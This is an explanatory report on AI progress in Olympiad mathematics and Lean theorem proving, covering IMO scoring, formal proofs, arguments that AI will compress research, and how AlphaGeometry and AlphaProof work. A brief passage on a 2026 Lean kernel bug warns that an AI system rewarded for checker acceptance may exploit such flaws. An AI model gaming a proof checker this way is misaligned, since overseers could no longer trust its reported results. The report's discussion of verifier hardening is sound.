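# AI progress in competition mathematics and formal theorem proving, 2024 to 2025

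## Contest problems, proofs and computer-checked proofs

Researchers use competition mathematics and formal theorem proving to measure how well artificial intelligence (AI) can reason. Competition mathematics consists of hard problems that talented students try to solve under exam conditions. Formal theorem proving means writing proofs in a language precise enough for a computer program to check every step. AI systems improved quickly at both in 2024 and 2025: one reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, and others reached gold a year later. Some writers on AI predict that systems able to replace human researchers would pack decades of progress into a few years, starting in fields where research doesn't depend on experiments. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so if they are right, it should speed up early, and there is now enough of a record to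 look for signs of this.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students under 20 who have not started university. It began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries. In 2026 it drew 666 students from 117 teams to Shanghai, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Each country sends up to six contestants, who work alone. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The IMO gives the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, as 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6, so problems 3 and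 6, the last on each day, are normally the hardest.

Contestants have to write out proofs, and a correct answer without one does not earn full marks. Each solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Before the contest, the jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, a contestant's own leaders and a group of coordinators assess the script separately, then meet to agree on a score. The host organisation recruits the coordinators from around the world.

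Partial progress earns partial credit, and a point or two can decide a medal. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026) include a contestant who solved four problems completely, scored zero on another, and earned one point on problem 6. That point raised the contestant's total from 28 to 29, the minimum for gold. Three teammates scored 22, one point short of silver.

The jury sets the scores needed for gold, silver and bronze after the marking. Under the regulations, at most half the contestants may receive medals, unless two thirds of the jury votes for more, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze should be about 1:2:3. *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) explains that since 2015 the jury has voted on charts of how many medals each option would give, without seeing the corresponding scores, to make it harder for leaders to vote in their own students'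 favour. The boundaries vary considerably from year to year, as the IMO's *Results* for 2024 and 2025 and the British and Myers figures for 2026 show.

| Year | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Gold medallists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29 | 22 | 16 | 58 of 609 |
| 2025 | 35 | 28 | 19 | 72 of 630 |
| 2026 | 29 | 23 | 16 | 55 of 666 |

A gold medal required the equivalent of four complete solutions plus one point in 2024, and five complete solutions in 2025. Roughly the top tenth of contestants won gold each year, so a "gold-medal score" shows how an AI system compares with that year's contestants, but it is a poor measure of how hard the mathematics was.

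### Other contests, and how they differ from research

Many AI evaluations use the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) describes it as a three-hour examination of 15 questions, each with a whole number between 0 and 999 as its answer. A program can easily mark it by comparing numbers, but a faulty argument that reaches the right number scores the same as a sound one. The MAA invites the top scorers to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where they have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems.

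The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and its graders also read written proofs. The unofficial *Putnam archive* gives the format as 12 problems in six hours, split into two sittings. The problems draw on university mathematics. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 students took the December 2025 competition. The top score was 110 out of 120, the average was about 10, and the median was 2.

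These problems are hard, but they differ from research problems. IMO rules ask countries to submit each proposed problem with its solution, and to draw on pre-university mathematics. A contestant therefore knows that a solution exists, that a strong student can find it in about ninety minutes, and that it needs only a fairly small set of concepts. A research mathematician often knows none of this. The statement may be false, the proof may take years or need definitions nobody has written down, and somebody has to decide that the question is worth asking. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on Google DeepMind's 2024 Olympiad system AlphaProof, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) concede that competitions are "not open-ended" but defend them as a standardised way to measure progress.

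A new IMO paper each July is hard to pass by memorising old solutions, unlike most tests that have been on the internet for years. The IMO's rules say problems should be new and must not have appeared in another competition, and team leaders have to tell the jury if they recognise one. A rising contest score is evidence about what AI systems can solve, but showing how much faster mathematics itself advances requires separate evidence.

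### What a formal proof is

A proof in a journal or an exam script is written in prose and symbols. It omits steps that the writer expects readers to fill in, and a grader has to judge whether the gaps are harmless. In a formal proof, the author writes both the statement and the argument in a language with fixed rules, including every detail that a program needs to check the proof. The program then accepts or rejects it. Most of the formal proofs in recent AI work are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker created by Leonardo de Moura. Lean's users share Mathlib, a library of already formalized definitions and theorems, so someone proving a theorem about prime numbers does not have to define a prime first.

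Lean represents a finished proof as a data structure called the proof term, which encodes the whole argument from axioms to conclusion. People seldom write proof terms directly. Instead, they use tactics, which are short commands that each carry the proof a step further. After every command, Lean displays the current state, which consists of the facts available and the goals still to prove.

A very small example is the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. Lean's *Tactics*, a chapter of the official tutorial, proves it with four kinds of command. With the variables slightly renamed, the proof looks like this, where `∧` means "and", `→` means "implies", and `Prop` declares that P and Q are statements:

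```
example (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro hPQ
  cases hPQ with
  | intro hP hQ =>
    constructor
    · exact hQ
    · exact hP
```

The first line states the theorem, and the word `by` tells Lean that tactics follow. The state then changes as shown below.

| Command | What it does | Facts available | Left to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | none | `P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P` |
| `intro hPQ` | assumes the left side of the implication and names it | `hPQ : P ∧ Q` | `Q ∧ P` |
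| `cases hPQ` | splits the assumption into its two halves | `hP : P` and `hQ : Q` | `Q ∧ P` |
| `constructor` | splits the goal into its two halves | `hP : P` and `hQ : Q` | `Q`, then `P` |
| `exact hQ` | supplies a fact that matches the first goal | `hP : P` and `hQ : Q` | `P` |
| `exact hP` | supplies a fact that matches the second goal | `hP : P` and `hQ : Q` | nothing |

The second `intro`, on the fourth line of the code, is the name of the rule that builds an "and" statement, not the tactic `intro`. If the last two lines were swapped, Lean would stop with an error, because `hP` is a proof of P and the goal at that point is Q. The finished proof term is in effect a function that takes a proof of "P and Q" and returns the same two pieces in the opposite order.

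Real proofs run to hundreds or thousands of such steps, and some tactics are large programs that search for an argument by themselves and can contain mistakes. Lean guards against these mistakes with its kernel, a small program that only checks proof terms. Every tactic has to produce a term, and the kernel checks that term without relying on the tactic, so bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, according to Lean's reference manual. The developers' guide *What is the kernel?* lists the kernel's tasks: it works out what type of object each expression is, simplifies expressions, decides whether two of them are equal by definition, and checks that new definitions of data types obey the rules. Lean treats a proof as an object whose type is the statement it proves, so the kernel checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type.

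The kernel's guarantee covers only the formal statement, so someone who mistranslates a theorem into Lean can get a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Lean also lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing step, though a simple command lists every assumption a theorem depends on and will expose the gap. The manual's section on validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately malicious ones. For such proofs, it recommends a stricter procedure in which the user writes the statement in a trusted file and a separate tool replays the proof through the kernel, an independently written checker, or both.

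An episode in July 2026 showed why the developers take that trouble. A researcher, Ramana Kumar, published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about what happens when one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Lean accepted the proof even though it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in the kernel. The file also got past a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the formal report. De Moura points out that an author could trigger the kernel bug only by sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally screens it, so nobody would hit it by writing tactics as usual. Still, an AI system rewarded whenever the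 checker accepts a proof may well find such a route.

The remedy so far has been to build more checkers. By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, was comparing some three dozen of them, including one written in COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel handled all 247 proofs correctly. It took about 34 minutes of processor time to recheck the Mathlib test file, the largest valid test, while the fastest alternative took about one minute. Checking a formal proof therefore takes little computing time, which matters a great deal for training AI.

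### Two routes to a machine proof

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. That writing includes textbooks, papers and worked solutions, so a large model also learns to produce similar mathematics, which is sometimes correct.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model makes many attempts, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AlphaZero, an earlier Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi this way. The rules of a board game determine who has won, and training a model on proofs requires a similarly definitive way to judge whether a proof is correct.

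Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a particular problem after training. A system can use more of it by searching through more possible proofs, writing out a longer chain of working, or making many attempts and keeping the best. This generally improves results but costs more. An IMO contestant gets nine hours in total, while a system can use as much computation as its owner will pay for, so a full comparison of scores must include the computation used.

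In the formal approach, the system writes its proofs in Lean, and the reward depends on whether Lean's kernel accepts them. Apart from rare bugs, this reward is always correct, and it requires neither a human grader nor a known solution. Training data is scarce, however. Hubert and colleagues first trained their model on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematical text, but for the next stage, which taught it to choose tactics, they could extract only about 300,000 examples from the human-written proofs in Mathlib. Tokens and examples are different units, but the gap is still enormous. Problems are also hard to state in Lean when they involve mathematics that Mathlib lacks. The same team left geometry out of its collection of past IMO problems because Mathlib could not yet handle Olympiad-style geometry. A formal prover has a further handicap at the IMO because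 an unfinished Lean proof fails, and there is no obvious way for it to earn the partial credit that human contestants rely on.

In the natural-language approach, the system writes ordinary mathematical prose. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year’s Math Olympiad* (2024) notes that the internet holds a great many problems with step-by-step human solutions. The model can also use any concept that people have written about, even if no one has added it to a formal library. The difficulty is grading, because a fluent proof with a gap looks much like a correct one. The IMO needs a marking scheme, two coordinators and a pair of team representatives to settle one student's score on one problem, a process no one can repeat for millions of training attempts.

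Developers have instead compared the final answer with a known one, as the AIME does, or had another model compare the steps with a reference proof. Hubert and colleagues object that the grading models "cannot be fully trusted" and that neither method helps with a problem nobody has solved. They had good reason to press this objection because they had built a formal system, but it is fair to the methods they list. The seriousness of the weakness depends on how good model graders can become, which was an open question in 2024.

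The routes also overlap, because a language model can translate problems from prose into Lean, giving a formal prover far more problems to train on than people have formalized by hand.

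## The argument that AI should speed research most where no experiments are needed

Raising and training a scientist takes decades, so the supply of research labour grows slowly. If software could do the same work, a company could add researchers by buying computer chips, and decades of discoveries might arrive in a few years. Three well-known versions of this "compression argument" appeared in 2024 and 2025, and they differ on which research would speed up and by how much.

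### Three versions of the compression argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the argument to AI research itself. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), he predicts that automated researchers would compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computation, and he puts the recent rate at roughly a factor of three a year, or 100,000 over a decade. The automated workforce might equal 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading laboratory, but he expects it to speed up progress only about tenfold. AI research would speed up first because people can do all of it on a computer, and robotics and other sciences would follow. He does not single out mathematics.

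In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the much broader claim that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once the two are equal, AI would account for most of the growth in total research effort. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work, they estimate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over those ten years. In their conservative scenario, it grows ten-million-fold.

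MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to bring the largest gains in fields that advance through "a priori reasoning or simulations", such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and high-energy physics.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concentrates on biology in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and predicts 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and a laboratory waiting for cells to grow may gain little from more intelligence. The limiting factors he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

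Amodei still thinks the returns to intelligence in biology are high. His main example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He doubts, however, that anyone could fit a century of biology into one year, because researchers have to repeat experiments a certain number of times to learn things that "can't be deduced logically". The essay mentions mathematics only in its definition of powerful AI, which would be able to prove unsolved theorems. But his reasoning extends easily to mathematics, since mathematicians spend most of their time on things they can deduce.

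Mathematics avoids laboratory delays but is still subject to human ones. A reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), predicts slower progress than Amodei does, on the grounds that human imperfections and institutions are tighter constraints than he allows. Mathematicians also still have to read, referee and absorb each other's work.

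### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula shows why the kind of work matters so much. Suppose that thinking makes up a share *p* of the work in a field, that AI makes the thinking *s* times as fast, and that everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one year now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* years, so:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster.

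| Share of work that is thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI improves from making thinking ten times faster to making it a hundred times faster, research becomes more than five times faster in a field where thinking originally took 99% of the time, but barely speeds up where it took half. Better AI therefore widens the gap in research speed between fields, and mathematics should advance faster than the laboratory sciences.

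In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), Karthik Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, guesses that AI could address about 90% of what holds back pure mathematics. That would speed it up about ten times, fitting a decade of progress into a year. For commercial aviation he guesses 30%, which would give a speed-up of about 1.4 times, because manufacturers still have to build prototypes, satisfy regulators and replace fleets.

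The figure of ten for mathematics is a ceiling that depends heavily on the 90% share. If the true share were 80%, the ceiling would be five, and if it were 95%, the ceiling would be twenty. Nobody has measured the share. Duraisamy warns that the bottlenecks interact and that their proportions could shift as AI improves. He also points out that a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds. This could explain fast progress in mathematics just as well as the lack of laboratories could.

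### How far thinking can replace everything else

Amdahl's law assumes that extra thinking does nothing to shorten the rest of the work. Economists usually relax this, since a laboratory with plenty of thinking time might design fewer and better experiments. Their standard tool is a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *K* the amount of everything else, such as equipment or computing power. Set both to 1 today and give them equal weight. The pace of research is then:

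*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = −1 the equation becomes Amdahl's law with *p* = 0.5. For any negative ρ, the term *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking increases without limit, so the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). That ceiling is 2 at ρ = −1, about 6 at ρ = −0.4, and 32 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, though extra thinking still brings diminishing returns.

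Much of the disagreement about compression is about the value of this parameter. When MacAskill and Moorhouse add physical inputs to their model, they use the version without a ceiling and give thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of American research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, a 600-fold rise in research effort then requires about 9,300 times as much thinking, far less than they expect AI to supply. With the same weights and ρ = −1, research effort could never rise more than 3.3-fold, however good the AI. They give reasons to expect substitution, including better-designed experiments, simulations and the reuse of old data, but these do not show that there is no ceiling.

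The economist Benjamin Jones thinks strong bottlenecks are common. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) divides research into tasks and asks what share of them machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. He cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found that bottlenecks were typically close to as strong as in Amdahl's law. That study compared teams of people with different abilities, so it is only indirect evidence about machines. Jones also observes that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

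In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending, and making them infinitely good at their current tasks makes research only 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give 1.5, but the money saved also pays for more people to do the remaining tasks. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, research could become at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times. The number of tasks AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does a few of them.

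Jones lists pure mathematics among the fields where superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously. But the figure of 225 is probably too high for a whole field, because it assumes that research groups can hire 15 times as much labour for the remaining tasks at the same wage. A single group might manage that, but the number of specialists in mathematics could not quickly grow 15-fold.

The two sides also disagree about how much faster mathematics would contribute to overall progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and similar subjects could supply a century's worth even if medicine made no progress. Jones replies that economies have bottlenecks too, and that slow-moving areas limit overall growth more than fast ones raise it. Mathematics itself could speed up a great deal under either view.

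### Computing power as a bottleneck in AI research

Like mathematics, AI research needs no physical laboratory. But it does need experiments, because researchers often have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and training takes computing power. If AI research stalls for lack of computing power, then doing without a laboratory is not enough to make a field advance rapidly. Whether it stalls also matters for mathematics, because the pace of AI research helps determine how quickly AI systems get better at thinking.

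Aschenbrenner thinks compute is probably the most important bottleneck, which is why he expects a million times the research effort to speed up progress only tenfold. Automated researchers could save compute by testing ideas on small models, avoiding bugs and predicting many results without running the experiments. He also reports a good objection from his friend James Bradbury, that if extra research effort helps so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning should contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories.

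Economists' estimates of ρ from other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15. If they hold for AI research on a fixed stock of chips, progress could become at most 2 to 100 times as fast, depending on the estimate. Tom Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), argues that such estimates are a poor guide because they come from settings where the ratio of workers to equipment changed perhaps twofold, and because they count additional workers rather than smarter ones. He adds that more efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, and tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year. One commenter objected to the equation itself, because it would imply that an AI company whose only computer was a man with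 an abacus could speed up progress only about fourfold by switching to modern chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly how easily compute and research staff substitute for each other. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they examined how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. They report the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when the inputs replace each other easily and near 0 when each is nearly useless without the other. Their basic model gave 2.58. A second model, which assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest current models, gave −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

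These results support opposite conclusions, and neither is secure. They rest on only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed, for lack of better data, that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. That assumption especially weakens the second model, because it amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant.

Other work has not settled the question either. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found that a plausible allowance for compute cuts estimated returns to AI research by a factor of three, putting all their estimates below the level needed for runaway progress. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they achieve. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that the algorithmic improvements that help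 large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) says this could slow progress but calls the evidence shaky.

A recent calculation suggests that runaway progress had not begun by September 2026. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate that the increase has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents arrived, and they think it is rising. They also describe the narrower possibility that progress accelerates only on work that is easy to verify, including many parts of mathematics.

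Mathematics also requires compute, since a system may search for a long time before it finds a proof, but that compute is used for the thinking itself. Checking the resulting argument does not require training a large model, so the dispute over experimental compute mostly does not apply to mathematics.

### Whether strong reasoners need many experiments

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, think people exaggerate the need for experiments in every science. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book, they accept the logic of Amdahl's law. In their example, a three-hour shopping trip includes two hours of travel on horseback, so a car ten times as fast makes the whole trip only two and a half times as fast. But they argue that a better thinker can also reduce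 the time spent on experiments by extracting more from existing data, running several tests at once or finding a quicker test. Engineers already plan space probes very carefully because a failed experiment costs so much.

If they are right, a field's *p* can change. Biology would come to resemble mathematics as AI improved, and mathematics would lead by less and for less time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's historical examples only partly support this view. The 1919 eclipse observations came years after Einstein's theory of general relativity, but Yudkowsky and Soares note that the theory already explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit. This shows how much a strong reasoner can get from old data, though astronomers had to collect that data first. The Human Genome Project took 13 years instead of the planned 15, and it sped up late because of better equipment as well as better methods. Yudkowsky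 and Soares concede that even a civilisation of brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results. The clearest case against going much further is Amodei's example of particle physics, where researchers have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them.

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder. If he is right, this would apply to mathematics too. In the formula, *s* would stop rising at some point, and even a field made up entirely of thinking would have a limit. Chollet offers this as a conjecture, and it does not specify where the limit lies.

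### What "fast" can mean

People who say that AI is speeding up mathematics may mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

*Capability gain* is a rise in what AI systems can solve on fixed tests. The compression argument depends on it, because AI cannot replace researchers unless it can do their work. Evidence for the argument would be earlier and larger gains on problems that need only thinking, including unsolved ones. Evidence against it would be gains that stalled as soon as problems stopped resembling contest questions, or equally quick gains on tasks that require laboratory work.

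Jones gives one reason why test scores are a weak guide to the pace of research. An exam adds up correct answers, whereas much research fails if any critical step fails. Five solutions out of six were enough for gold at the 2025 IMO, but a research proof that is missing one step does not establish its theorem.

*Research compression* is the number of years of progress, at the earlier human pace, that a field makes in one calendar year. The argument is about this quantity, which is much harder to measure. Favourable evidence would be a broad set of results that specialists had expected to take decades, along with a greater speedup in mathematics than in the experimental sciences. A few solved problems would not be enough, because they may be the ones that suit AI. A count of papers would be even weaker evidence, because AI makes papers easy to write.

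The argument would be in doubt if AI did most of a field's thinking a hundred times as fast but the field moved only 1.5 times as fast as before, because Amdahl's law would then imply that thinking had been only about a third of the work. If biology sped up as much as mathematics, AI might still be speeding up research, but the lack of experiments would not be what mattered. The argument describes AI that can replace researchers, and Amdahl's law predicts slow progress while people still do much of the work. A fair test therefore has to compare the speed-up with the share of the work that AI has taken over.

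*Lead time* is the interval between a discovery and its practical use. To illustrate compression, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, with about 200 days between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. The real interval was about six and a half years, and most of the work during it was industrial. If AI discoveries reached use in months when comparable ones had taken years, that would be evidence that lead times were getting shorter. A growing stock of unused results would be evidence against this.

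Some mathematical results can go straight into software. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found algorithmic improvements that cut language models' training time by 1%. Other results have to pass through factories, regulators or clinical trials, and doing the mathematics without experiments does not speed up those steps. Long delays there would not undermine the argument that AI should speed up mathematics, but they would weaken MacAskill and Moorhouse's larger claim about a century of technology in a decade.

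## July 2024: a silver-medal score with formal proof search

At the start of 2024, the usual test for formal provers was miniF2F, a set of high-school competition problems translated into formal languages. Hubert and colleagues give the leading published scores before that summer's IMO as 36.6% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-f, 41.0% for Meta's HyperTree Proof Search and 43.4% for InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B. Most miniF2F problems are much easier than IMO problems, and such systems could solve only a small fraction of the easiest past IMO problems.

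Some of the benchmark's statements were false as translated, so no prover could prove them, and others had contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows. Hubert and colleagues corrected these errors before testing AlphaProof, so their scores are only roughly comparable with earlier ones.

In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's IMO problems, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved three others in Lean.

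### AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry 2

Geometry needed its own system because Mathlib had gaps in the subject. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first version, AlphaGeometry, that January. It pairs a symbolic engine with a small language model. The engine repeatedly applies a fixed list of geometric rules, along with algebra for comparing angles, ratios and lengths, to the known facts until it reaches the theorem or can derive nothing more. Many Olympiad proofs depend on adding a point to the diagram, which the engine cannot do, so the language model suggests one.

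In a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC, the task might be to prove that angles B and C are equal. If the engine cannot find a proof, the model can propose a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so they are congruent, and angles B and C are equal. On harder problems, the model and the engine take turns for up to 16 rounds, and the search carries forward up to 512 alternative sets of constructions.

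Hardly any human geometry proofs existed in a suitable formal language, so Trinh and colleagues generated their own. They sampled nearly a billion random starting configurations, and the engine derived every fact it could from each. They then traced each fact back to the points its proof had used. Some of these were auxiliary points, which don't appear in the statement of the fact, just as D doesn't appear in the claim about angles B and C. The model learned to propose auxiliary points from these examples. After removing duplicates, the team had 100 million theorems with proofs, about 9 million of which used auxiliary points.

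AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 IMO geometry problems set since 2000. Its specialised language could not express every problem, so the test left out topics such as geometric inequalities. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later tested AlphaGeometry and AlphaGeometry2 on all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, rewritten as 50 tasks.

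| Solver | Original 30 problems | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| AlphaGeometry 2's engine alone | 15 | 16 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |

In the human figures, partial marks count as fractions of a problem, so a score of 4 out of 7 counts as 0.57. Contestants also worked from problems written in ordinary language and had a time limit, so the comparison is approximate.

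The gap between 14 and 25 may overstate the language model's contribution, because later work achieved much of the same improvement with Wu's method, a decades-old technique that turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and solves it by algebra. Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, but *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found it much stronger. Combined with AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine, it solved 21 without any language model, and adding it to the full AlphaGeometry brought the total to 27.

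*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) went further and replaced the model's suggestions with random points, which also solved 25 problems. Hand-written rules for choosing points solved 28. The paper's research team suspected that bugs in AlphaGeometry's code could let faulty proofs through, so they had an IMO gold medallist check the proofs. At least on these 30 problems, a fast engine and many attempts can therefore do much of what the trained model seemed to do.

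AlphaGeometry 2 improved on nearly every part of the original. Its language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%, and can now describe problems about moving points. Its engine is more than 300 times faster, which cut the average run time on a set of 25 problems from almost 20 minutes to under 4 seconds. Its language models use Google's Gemini architecture and trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems.

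The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which makes some proofs much easier. Suppose two lines intersect at X and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. The model can define a second point, X′, where the first line meets the circle. If the engine proves that X′ also lies on the second line, then X and X′ are the same point, so X is on the circle.

Several searches run in parallel, some trying many constructions and others following a few more deeply. When an attempt fails, the search stores any facts it has proved about the original problem in a database that the other searches can use. On 26 past problems that needed extra points, the model solved only 2 when it gave its single most likely suggestion, but 9 when it could sample 32 different ones without a search tree.

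Six of the eight tasks that AlphaGeometry 2 failed could not be stated in its language because they involved inequalities or a variable number of points. It attempted the other two. Chervonyi and colleagues also tested it on 30 of the hardest problems that experts had nominated for the IMO but that never appeared there, and it solved 20. A later system, InternGeometry, solved 44 of the 50 IMO tasks using only about 13,000 training examples, according to *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

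### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof covers the rest of the Olympiad syllabus, working in Lean. Its core is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The network takes Lean's current state as input and outputs six tactics to try next, along with an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will take.

A tree search uses both outputs. Each node of the tree is a Lean state, and each branch is a tactic that leads from one state to another. The search repeats three steps:

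1. Starting from the theorem, it follows the most promising branches until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored.
2. The network proposes tactics there, and Lean runs them. The search throws away any that cause an error and merges those that lead to the same state.
3. The network estimates the difficulty of the new position, and the search uses that estimate to update every state on the path back to the theorem.

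To choose a branch in the first step, the search picks the tactic *a* in state *s* with the highest value of:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · π(*a* | *s*)^(1/τ) · √(total visits to all tactics in *s*) / (visits to *a* + 1)

The first term, *Q*, is high when a proof seems close. If the estimated number of remaining tactics is *T*, *Q* equals 0.99^(*T* − 1), which is 1 for one tactic, 0.96 for five and 0.61 for fifty. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely tried. In it, π is the probability the network gives the tactic, and *c* controls how much the search explores. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which makes the probabilities almost equal. Differences in the network's original probabilities therefore mainly affect which tactics enter the tree.

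AlphaProof can keep the whole search tree and return to any earlier state because, unlike a chess program, it has no opponent and doesn't have to commit to a move. It also samples more tactics from the network at states it visits often, since the first six may not include the right one.

AlphaProof's reward is −1 for every tactic, so training favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proof, as `constructor` did in the earlier example about "P and Q", AlphaProof scores the split goal by its longest branch. If one part needs 3 more tactics and the other needs 5, the split goal has a value of −5. The state just before the split has a value of −6, because the splitting tactic adds another −1. Adding up the branches would have given −8 and −9.

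| Tactics needed on the two branches | Value under AlphaProof's rule | Value if the branches were added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | −5 | −8 |
| 4 and 4 | −4 | −8 |
| 1 and 7 | −7 | −8 |

All three splits take eight tactics, but AlphaProof's rule favors the even one. Hubert and colleagues chose the rule to encourage the system to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty. At a split, the search also prioritizes whichever unproved part looks hardest. Every part has to be proved, so work on the easy ones is wasted if the hard one is impossible.

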